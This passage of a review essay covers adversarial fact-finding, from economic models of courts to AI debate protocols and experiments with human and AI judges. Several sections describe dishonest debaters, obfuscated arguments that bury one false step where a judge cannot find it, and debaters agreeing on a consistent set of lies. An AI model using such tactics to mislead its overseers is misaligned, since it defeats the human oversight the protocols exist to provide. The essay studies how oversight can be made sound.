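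For example, suppose the average is 10, γ is 1 and the true amount is 12. The plaintiff claims 12.84, at a cost of 1.35, and the judge awards 12. If the plaintiff honestly claimed 12, the judge would assume that this was also exaggerated and award only 11.37. Tullock was therefore right that parties may waste effort on distortion, but in this equilibrium they do not duplicate each other's testimony, and the distortion does not mislead the judge.

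Hearing both sides can also reduce lying. In a companion paper, *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when only one does. However, the judge can correct for the distortion only by knowing what lying costs. If a false claim costs no more than a true one, the judge learns nothing from the size of the claim.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies a different problem, in which experts pay to acquire information and may then conceal it. Suppose favourable evidence exists but an expert has not looked for it. The judge suspects the silent expert of hiding unfavourable evidence. If other experts are also reporting, their evidence will on average move the judge back towards the truth, which here is favourable, so the first expert loses less by not searching.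 Each expert therefore does less research when the others do more, and the judge may learn more from a single biased expert than from several, even if some of them have opposing biases.

The same economists find a related effect in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026). When disclosing information is costly, adding parties makes each one less willing to disclose, and the judge can end up worse off even if the parties have opposing interests. When concealing information is costly, adding parties makes each one more willing to disclose. An overseer who wants to benefit from rivalry should therefore try to lower the cost of presenting evidence and raise the cost of hiding it.

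Letting each side question the other does not necessarily improve decisions. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a party who presents one piece of evidence and may be hiding another. The opponent's questions sometimes expose a dishonest party, but they can also make an honest one look dishonest. With cross-examination alone, some errors in favour of the party who testified become errors in favour of the questioner, and the total stays the same. The parties also gather less evidence, so decisions get worse on average. If the party's own lawyer can ask further questions after the cross-examination, the judge makes fewer errors with the same evidence than in a trial without any cross-examination. But the parties still have less reason to gather evidence, so decisions could get better or worse overall.

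### One side searches more

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court that bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and compare it with an inquisitorial court that averages all the evidence it collects. They find that neither method is always better.

The adversarial estimate can be biased if one side searches more than the other. Suppose each piece of evidence is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the correct answer is the mean, 0.5. The plaintiff presents the highest number it finds, the defendant presents the lowest, and the judge averages the two. With *n* draws each, the plaintiff's number is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) and the defendant's is 1/(*n* + 1). With nine draws each, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the judge's estimate is on average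 0.5. If the defendant draws only once while the plaintiff still draws nine times, the defendant's number is on average 0.5 and the judge's estimate rises to 0.7.

| Plaintiff's draws | Defendant's draws | Expected estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 19 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from 0.5. When the plaintiff alone increases its search from one draw to nine, the typical error rises from 0.20 to 0.25, even though the two sides together have examined five times as much evidence. When the defendant also makes nine draws, the error falls to 0.06. Equal searching has diminishing returns, since ten more draws by each side reduce the error by only another 0.03.

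The adversarial estimate is slightly more accurate than an average of all 18 draws when each side has nine, but less accurate than the average when each side has only two. The advantage at nine draws depends on the numbers having fixed limits at 0 and 1, which makes the extremes unusually informative. If rare pieces of evidence can fall far from the truth, choosing the best piece from each side works much worse.

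An opponent's response can also increase one side's disadvantage. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, studies two adversaries who pay to acquire public information. When searching becomes more expensive for one, that side collects less and the other collects more. Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains (2008), finds that in criminal cases the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate, so the inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls the spending, may still be better.

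A judge can correct for unequal searching by finding out how hard each side looked, since a side's best number alone does not show how many draws it came from. In the example with nine draws against one, a judge who knows those counts can subtract 0.2 from the estimate, which lowers the typical error to 0.15.

### When the judge misreads the evidence

Two sides with the same evidence may interpret it differently. In *Adversarial decision-making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) model two parties who each propose an explanation of the facts, such as rival economists' predictions of how a merger will affect prices. If the judge can always tell which explanation fits the facts better, both parties offer the best one, because a party that slants its explanation will lose to a rival whose explanation is slightly more accurate. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, both parties slant their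 explanations, and the decision can be biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme one. The bias shrinks as the judge becomes more discerning or the evidence grows.

The judge's choice follows the same formula as Tullock's contest, except that each side's fit to the evidence takes the place of its spending. A high exponent means that the judge responds sharply to small differences. In a spending contest this increases spending, but in this model it moves the parties towards the truth, because they can improve their chance of winning only by fitting the evidence better.

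### Experiments on accuracy

Thibaut and colleagues (1972) tested whether hearing opposing advocates helps people set aside their prior opinions. In their experiment, either two people presented the facts, as in an adversarial trial, or one person presented them all. The decision makers' initial bias influenced their verdicts less when two people presented.

Block and colleagues (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncover hidden facts. In the inquisitorial one, the referee who decided the case also ran the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses. This procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only the party who deserved to lose knew the damaging fact. The adversarial procedure did better when the party who deserved to win had a clue about what the opponent was hiding. This qualifies both Posner's and Tullock's arguments, since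 a determined opponent is most useful when they have some idea what to look for.

Boudreau and McCubbins tested competing experts with multiple-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, and gained or lost 50 cents depending on whether they were right. Before they answered, two other participants who had seen the solution each recommended an answer. One expert benefited if the group answered correctly and the other if it answered incorrectly, but the group did not know which was which. In theory, participants should have ignored both experts, but they made better decisions than a control group that worked alone.

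The improvement came from cases in which both experts told the truth. Participants assumed that two experts who agreed were probably right, and this rule worked because even the expert with opposing interests was sometimes honest. AI debaters may not be as honest, because training that rewards only winning gives them no incentive to recommend the answer that makes them lose.

Other versions of the experiment depended less on the experts' goodwill. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often made experts more honest and improved decisions further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones, and the threat of verification worked much better when combined with a small penalty. In another version, the experts could exchange reasons. This did not make them more honest, and their recommendations always conflicted, but participants still made better decisions than when experts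 gave no reasons. The arguments must have helped participants see which answer was right.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), by the same researchers, found that competing testimony alone did not help unsophisticated participants decide like sophisticated ones. People may also decline information. In an experiment that Boudreau and McCubbins describe, 97% of participants chose to receive information when it was free, 50% when it had a small cost and only 4% when the cost was larger.

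### Conditions for informative rivalry

The favourable results share several conditions. The judge must be able to check the claims, or at least know how hard they are to fake. The two sides need comparable resources, unless the judge knows how unequal they are and can correct for it. The opponent must know roughly where to look for errors. The judge must also draw the right conclusion from the evidence, including from what is missing.

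Two copies of the same AI model have equal resources almost by design. But equal resources do not guarantee that either copy will find a flaw, since both may miss it for the same reason.

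## The cost of defending truth and falsehood in AI debate

Even when two debaters have equal resources, the honest one may have the harder task. A dishonest debater only has to make a false argument look sound, while an honest one has to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Debate favours the truth only if the honest debater has enough resources to do this.

Researchers study how hard it is to defend true and false claims in AI debate using complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems need. Their results concern the advantage a debater gains by lying, the work an honest debater has to do, and the judge's workload. A set of debate rules, called a protocol, can keep one of these small while letting another grow without limit.

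### Following one disputed branch

Irving and colleagues designed debate so that a judge could settle a large question without examining most of it. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million.

Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her false total of 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob names a half where her count is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given the correct count at the start and stayed honest, Bob could never have led her to a false claim.

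The same method works for other arguments that split into smaller claims. The full set of reasons may form an enormous tree, but a debate follows only one branch, and each debater tries to steer it towards the other's errors. For this to work, a debater who is wrong on the disputed point must lose, however good the rest of its case is.

Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The judge's computing time must stay within the same kind of limit. A judge working alone under that limit can answer only questions in P, and a judge who checks one adviser's solution can answer those in NP. Most computer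 scientists believe that both classes are much smaller than PSPACE.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power and assumes the judge never makes a mistake on the last small step. In the prime example, Bob has to know the correct count for every range Alice describes. This is easy for primes below a million, but for primes below 10^100, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10^50 steps. They call their complexity results analogies and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

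The theorem keeps the judge's workload small, and it removes the liar's advantage if the debaters have unlimited computing power. But it doesn't limit how much computation the honest debater may need.

### When nobody can find the error

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it solved the problem another way. But to win, it has to name the faulty step, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 1,000. If the faulty step is itself an argument of 1,000 steps with one unknown error, and the honest debater has to find that error too, its chance falls to one in a million.

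Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate such obfuscated arguments with an example from cryptography. If someone multiplies two large random primes, a fast test can show that the product is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. With almost no work, a dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and say that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. Both debaters can run the test and learn that a factor exists, but an opponent who could keep finding the range that contains it as the ranges shrank could break a widely used form of encryption.

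The judge cannot accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. Suppose the judge thinks the 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden error, and checks steps at random. After 100 correct steps, the probability that the argument is sound has risen from 50% to only 53%. After 500, it is 67%. The judge has to check about 950 steps to be 95% confident, so the debate saves the judge almost no checking.

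In the contest models of lawsuits, both sides usually needed similar effort to gain the same influence. In AI debate, a lie that takes very little effort to tell may take more effort to refute than any debater can manage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments emerged in earlier experiments, which suggests to them that training could lead debaters to use this tactic in some settings.

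### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed one response to the problem, which they credit to Barnes and Christiano (2020). In their protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

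If an argument has 1,000 such steps, Bob can go through them all, predict what a person would say about each, and find the faulty one. This takes him little more computation than carrying out the reasoning himself. The judge still makes only one judgment, and Alice gains nothing from unlimited computing power, because any argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one step that a person would reject. The cryptographic trick also fails, because Alice would need an argument far too long to write if she had to rule out every possible factor one at a time.

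Doubly-efficient debate limits the liar's advantage, the honest side's effort and the judge's workload, but it covers fewer questions because someone has to write out the complete argument.

This restriction matters when a model has learned shortcuts that people do not share. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that solves a problem in a few steps, each of which takes many more to justify to a person. If the model needs 1,000 steps and each requires 1,000 human-sized ones, the full argument has a million steps. Letting Alice justify only the step that Bob disputes would reduce her work to 2,000 steps, but it would also bring back the obfuscation problem, because Bob would have to choose among 1,000 shortcuts without knowing which one is wrong.

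The same post explores a partial remedy in which Bob challenges Alice to solve related problems where he has hidden a solution. If she cannot solve them, she probably does not know the answers she claims to know. This works for only some kinds of problem.

Another complication is that people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out those with clear methodological flaws. The protocol has a version for such cases, in which Alice states how likely a person is to see a flaw in a given study, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

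When Bob does not object, a random draw with the stated probability decides which answer the debate continues from. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can choose the result. This addresses a weakness that Irving and colleagues had left open, where a dishonest debater simulating random events could choose the outcome at each step so that every step looked plausible but the final outcome was extremely unlikely.

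The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small errors in the stated probabilities, but not with the length of the argument. Even if an error in the probabilities can shift the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the published formula calls for about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. A practical version would need much looser tolerances. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately.

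### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, is meant to save effort by following only one branch of the argument, without requiring the honest side to locate the error. Alice, the prover, divides a question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and divides that claim in turn. At the lowest level, a human settles the dispute.

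In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct and says the conclusion is certainly false. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so the best she can do is pick a step, which is probably correct, and object that 99.9% is too low. She is right, but Bob is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and her reward is proportional to his error. If she hides the mistake again among 1,000 smaller claims, the discrepancy shrinks to about one in a million. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice because she now has to find the error she hid.

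Bob could try to cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. To prevent this, the protocol compares his estimates from one round to the next. His probabilities for the smaller claims imply a probability for the claim they support, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how this implied probability will differ from his earlier estimate. If Bob calls a true claim unlikely, he must either keep underrating some part of it until a human judgment exposes him, or change his estimates and be penalized for the inconsistency. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so Alice gains more by catching him than she lost in earlier rounds.

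Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rewards. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover with a true claim can win. If Alice can answer every smaller claim and her argument is stable in a sense explained below, she earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has. Here *d* is the number of levels in the debate, and *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

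The second result, soundness, means that a prover cannot gain by being dishonest. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most the minimum an honest Alice earns, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.0031 plus the error term. Training depends on detecting this small difference, and the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*.

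The soundness result limits the liar's advantage and ties the amount of computation Bob needs to the amount Alice needs, since his strategy consists largely of querying her model. The paper calls the two amounts comparable, but the multiplier can be large because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 64 when Alice divides a claim in two and more than a billion when she divides it in ten, so the general guarantee is practical only if she divides long arguments in stages.

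The proof also leaves open how to find such a Bob. It builds his strategy through a procedure that needs the correct answers, and the authors point out that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a computationally feasible estimator exists, but not that training will produce one.

The honest outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as it can. If Alice commits first and her arguments almost always meet the conditions, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so Alice may still answer any particular one incorrectly.

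### True claims that the judge must reject

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cannot greatly change its conclusion. It is *ρ*-stable if, for any *ε*, changing each smaller claim from its true value with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρ* times *ε*. The 2025 version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 includes them as authors.

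Li and colleagues explain the idea with a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. The table applies their reasoning to 99 papers. The last column shows the chance of finding an error by checking, at random, one of the papers Alice says support the claim, if she is lying about the majority and has made as few false statements as possible.

| What Alice says | False statements needed to mislead | Sensitivity *ρ* | Chance that one check finds an error |
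|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 papers support the claim | 41 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A liar can easily hide a single false statement when the conclusion depends on every paper, but not when it rests on a comfortable majority of them. The sensitivity is the reciprocal of the chance in the last column.

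Prover-estimator debate needs stability only to protect true claims. Without it, a false claim still gains no advantage, but a true one may lose. The claims at risk are those for which every feasible argument is fragile, such as a long proof in which each line is essential, or a finding that depends on a majority of one. If a true conclusion depends on a sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps, Alice and Bob may both know that it is true, but the judge will still have to reject it because nothing in the debate distinguishes it from an obfuscated falsehood.

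But Alice needs only one stable argument, and she can sometimes build one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if any single test proves little. For mathematical claims, they suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for questions that rest on uncertain evidence. This division seems sensible, but many important questions involve both mathematical claims and uncertain evidence. An engineering design, for example, may depend on both noisy measurements and a long calculation in which one wrong sign ruins the result.

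### Checking at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice divides a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those smaller claims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from that calculation, and the debate continues with it. A human judges the last claim.

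Bob can catch Alice without knowing or estimating where the error is. If her original answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of landing on another false statement, so a debate with *d* levels catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. Suppose every claim rests on 99 smaller ones, of which Alice says 66 are true, and the debate has three levels. She then loses each debate with probability at least 1/59, and about 175 repetitions catch her with 95% probability. Each repetition uses at most one human judgment, while an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 statements at the lowest level.

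The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each individual question, and the honest strategy is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This equilibrium should be easier to reach in training because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other's latest strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. If every level has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the questions at the lowest level are all different, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* questions, which is 53 in the example with three levels. This count includes the questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say.

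For an argument of 1,000 necessary steps it comes to 900, close to the 950 checks in the earlier calculation. Dividing the argument differently doesn't help. If Alice arranges the steps in three levels of ten, the sensitivity at each level is 10, and 10³ is again 1,000. The protocol therefore limits the liar's chance of escaping, but the honest side and the judge must do more work as the argument becomes more fragile, and the lower bound shows that most of this work is unavoidable.

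To do better, a protocol would have to use additional structure in human judgment. Classical proof systems achieve more by using the exact rules of the computation they check, but nobody can write down the rules that a human judge follows. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The computation also has to be fixed in advance, while in debate Alice can choose her next set of claims as she goes.

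### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's workload separately from the debaters' by counting the bits (binary digits) of a debate that the judge must read to decide it correctly.

Suppose the answer comes from a computation with a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means, then three more for its result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit. Up to technical details, the problems a judge can settle with so little reading are the same PSPACE problems that debate could already solve in theory. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the number of bits the judge reads must grow at least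 in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. Random spot checks hardly reduce this minimum.

These figures apply only to the judge. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the debate may be as long as the whole computation, so the result does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The number of bits the judge reads also doesn't measure how hard a human judgment is. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address, which anyone can look up, while deciding whether a paragraph of legal reasoning is sound takes much longer. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

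### What debaters should optimise

In all these protocols, a winning honest strategy exists under certain conditions, but debaters still have to learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that learning deserves more attention because an AI system's main advantage over people is probably what it has learned about the world, not raw computing power. In their model, a proposer answers a series of questions and defends each answer against a responder. The judge announces a verdict on each debate, but nobody tells the debaters the true answer. They also don't know exactly how the judge decides and have to work it out from the verdicts.

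Lechner and colleagues found that counting wins and losses can be a poor objective in this setting. In one example, every round repeats the same question, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the right answer. With the weak one, the judge accepts whatever the responder says. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, a wrong answer backed by the weak argument never loses. The proposer starts with this combination a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds is at least 250. If the responder always disagrees, it is at most 1.5.

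The agreeable responder is optimal if the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, because every responder loses every round to a proposer who is always right and argues well. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which for the responder means the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets, which limits how long a false answer can survive if both debaters can keep their regret low. However, a responder that tried to win as often as possible would also learn to disagree in this example, so the result exposes a gap in the worst-case guarantee but is not evidence that ordinary training produces agreeable responders.

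Low regret is not always achievable. In another constructed example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should explore cooperative training. But their cooperative debaters share the goal of answering correctly, and an overseer cannot directly reward correct answers without knowing them. This is why Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty, since the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

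Wrong verdicts also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning, where the learner eventually sees a label for each question and *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes in the long run. Cooperating debaters could learn some problems with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d* on those problems, even when the debaters want to find the truth.

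## How much of a debate informs the judge

The guarantees for debate assume that debaters play well and that the judge rules correctly on the last small step. To test how well existing models and people meet these assumptions, researchers prompt models to debate questions with known answers and count how often the judge answers correctly. These experiments don't train the debaters on the verdicts, so the results show how the arguments affect the judge's accuracy, but not what models would learn if they were rewarded for winning.

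### Evidence the judge cannot see

The first clear gains came from questions about a text that the judge could not read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a science-fiction story and a tool that marked genuine quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They found that debate beat consultancy on all nine, but they considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when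 the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text.

When the judge cannot see the text being debated, debaters can help simply by passing on evidence from it. Verified quotations cannot be forged, which is the most favourable case in economic models of advocacy. But an overseer of advanced AI can often see the whole answer and still have no reliable way to tell whether it is correct.

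### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, so neither model had to defend a position it rejected. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison case, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic, which is a fairer form of consultancy than one that assigns the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

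The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program could check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution (consultancy / debate) |
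|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate. The last column, based on a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, gives the share in which the judge worked through the problem instead of relying on what the others had said.

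Two conditions separate the successful pairings from the others. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was slightly worse at this than the gpt-oss judge in one and only 0.7 points better than the small Qwen judge in the other. The critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that does not explain why only some succeeded.

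The judge must also check the critic's claims. When a critic disagreed with the proposer, the judges in the unsuccessful pairings often summarised the disagreement without checking who was right. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. Its score hardly changed, so an overseer who looked only at scores would have missed that the critic was replacing the judge's own checking.

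In the successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at about the same rate. The critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Accepting fewer incorrect solutions matters for training because rewarding flawed reasoning is worse than withholding a reward from a correct answer.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings support a hypothesis but cannot establish a general law. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition is enough alone. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming tasks, so these conditions are hard to separate from more general differences in ability.

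Another limitation is that the judge added little. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A judge is valuable when the critic might mislead, but these critics had no incentive to do so. They erred mostly by approving wrong solutions and seldom by inventing objections.

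### Rebuttals that change nothing

After the opening speeches, the proposer and critic each wrote a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and found no measurable change in the judges' performance. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

Kenton and colleagues had also found that the number of turns made little difference. In the theory of debate, replies help the judge because an objection may be false. A judge who can run a program on the critic's counterexample can check the objection without a reply from the proposer. For such tasks, Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that takes less work: an answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

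Dropping rebuttals everywhere would be premature. The proposer's reply might be more useful when the critic has a reason to invent flaws or when the judge cannot test the objection. Rebuttals could also help in training, an effect these experiments did not measure.

### People who start with the wrong belief

People who judge factual claims often start with an opinion and can do little to test what they read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments across five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each of two competing statements on subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again.

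In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit such beliefs.

The debates seem to have conveyed real information, because 19 of the 54 participants who were initially wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were initially right switched away from it. Guessing again would also have moved accuracy from 41% towards 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. Still, the final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than chance.

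Consultancy, in which participants heard a single advocate, made them more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy among the 80 participants went from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 18 did the reverse. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. When a consultant argued against a participant's initially correct answer, the participant kept it only 49% of the time.

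The difference between debate and consultancy depended on what participants already believed. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after debate but fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. Sceptics became more accurate after both, rising from 62% to 69% with debate and from 59% to 64% with consultancy, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

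Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who had heard a consultant would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

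Carro and colleagues found a larger gain than Rahman and colleagues did, but Carro's participants started 22 points lower. Both experiments assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time, which favors debate when the two methods are compared. The improvement from before to after a debate is stronger evidence than that comparison. But neither experiment included a group that read a neutral summary of the same facts, so part of the benefit may come from the information itself rather than the rivalry.

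### AI judges and the capability gap

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. The smaller ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

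The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when its assigned belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

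Rahman and colleagues had more success with personas. They gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for the same AI model without a persona. Carro and colleagues found no comparable advantage, so personas do not seem to improve judges reliably.

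Researchers have also asked whether debate still works as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and selecting the one a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller.

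The size of the gap in ability between debater and judge is by itself a poor guide to whether debate will help the judge. In the experiments on code, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 points more than its own, but debate helped only the Qwen debater's judge. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from debate as a judge, even though its debater solved five times as many puzzles as it did.

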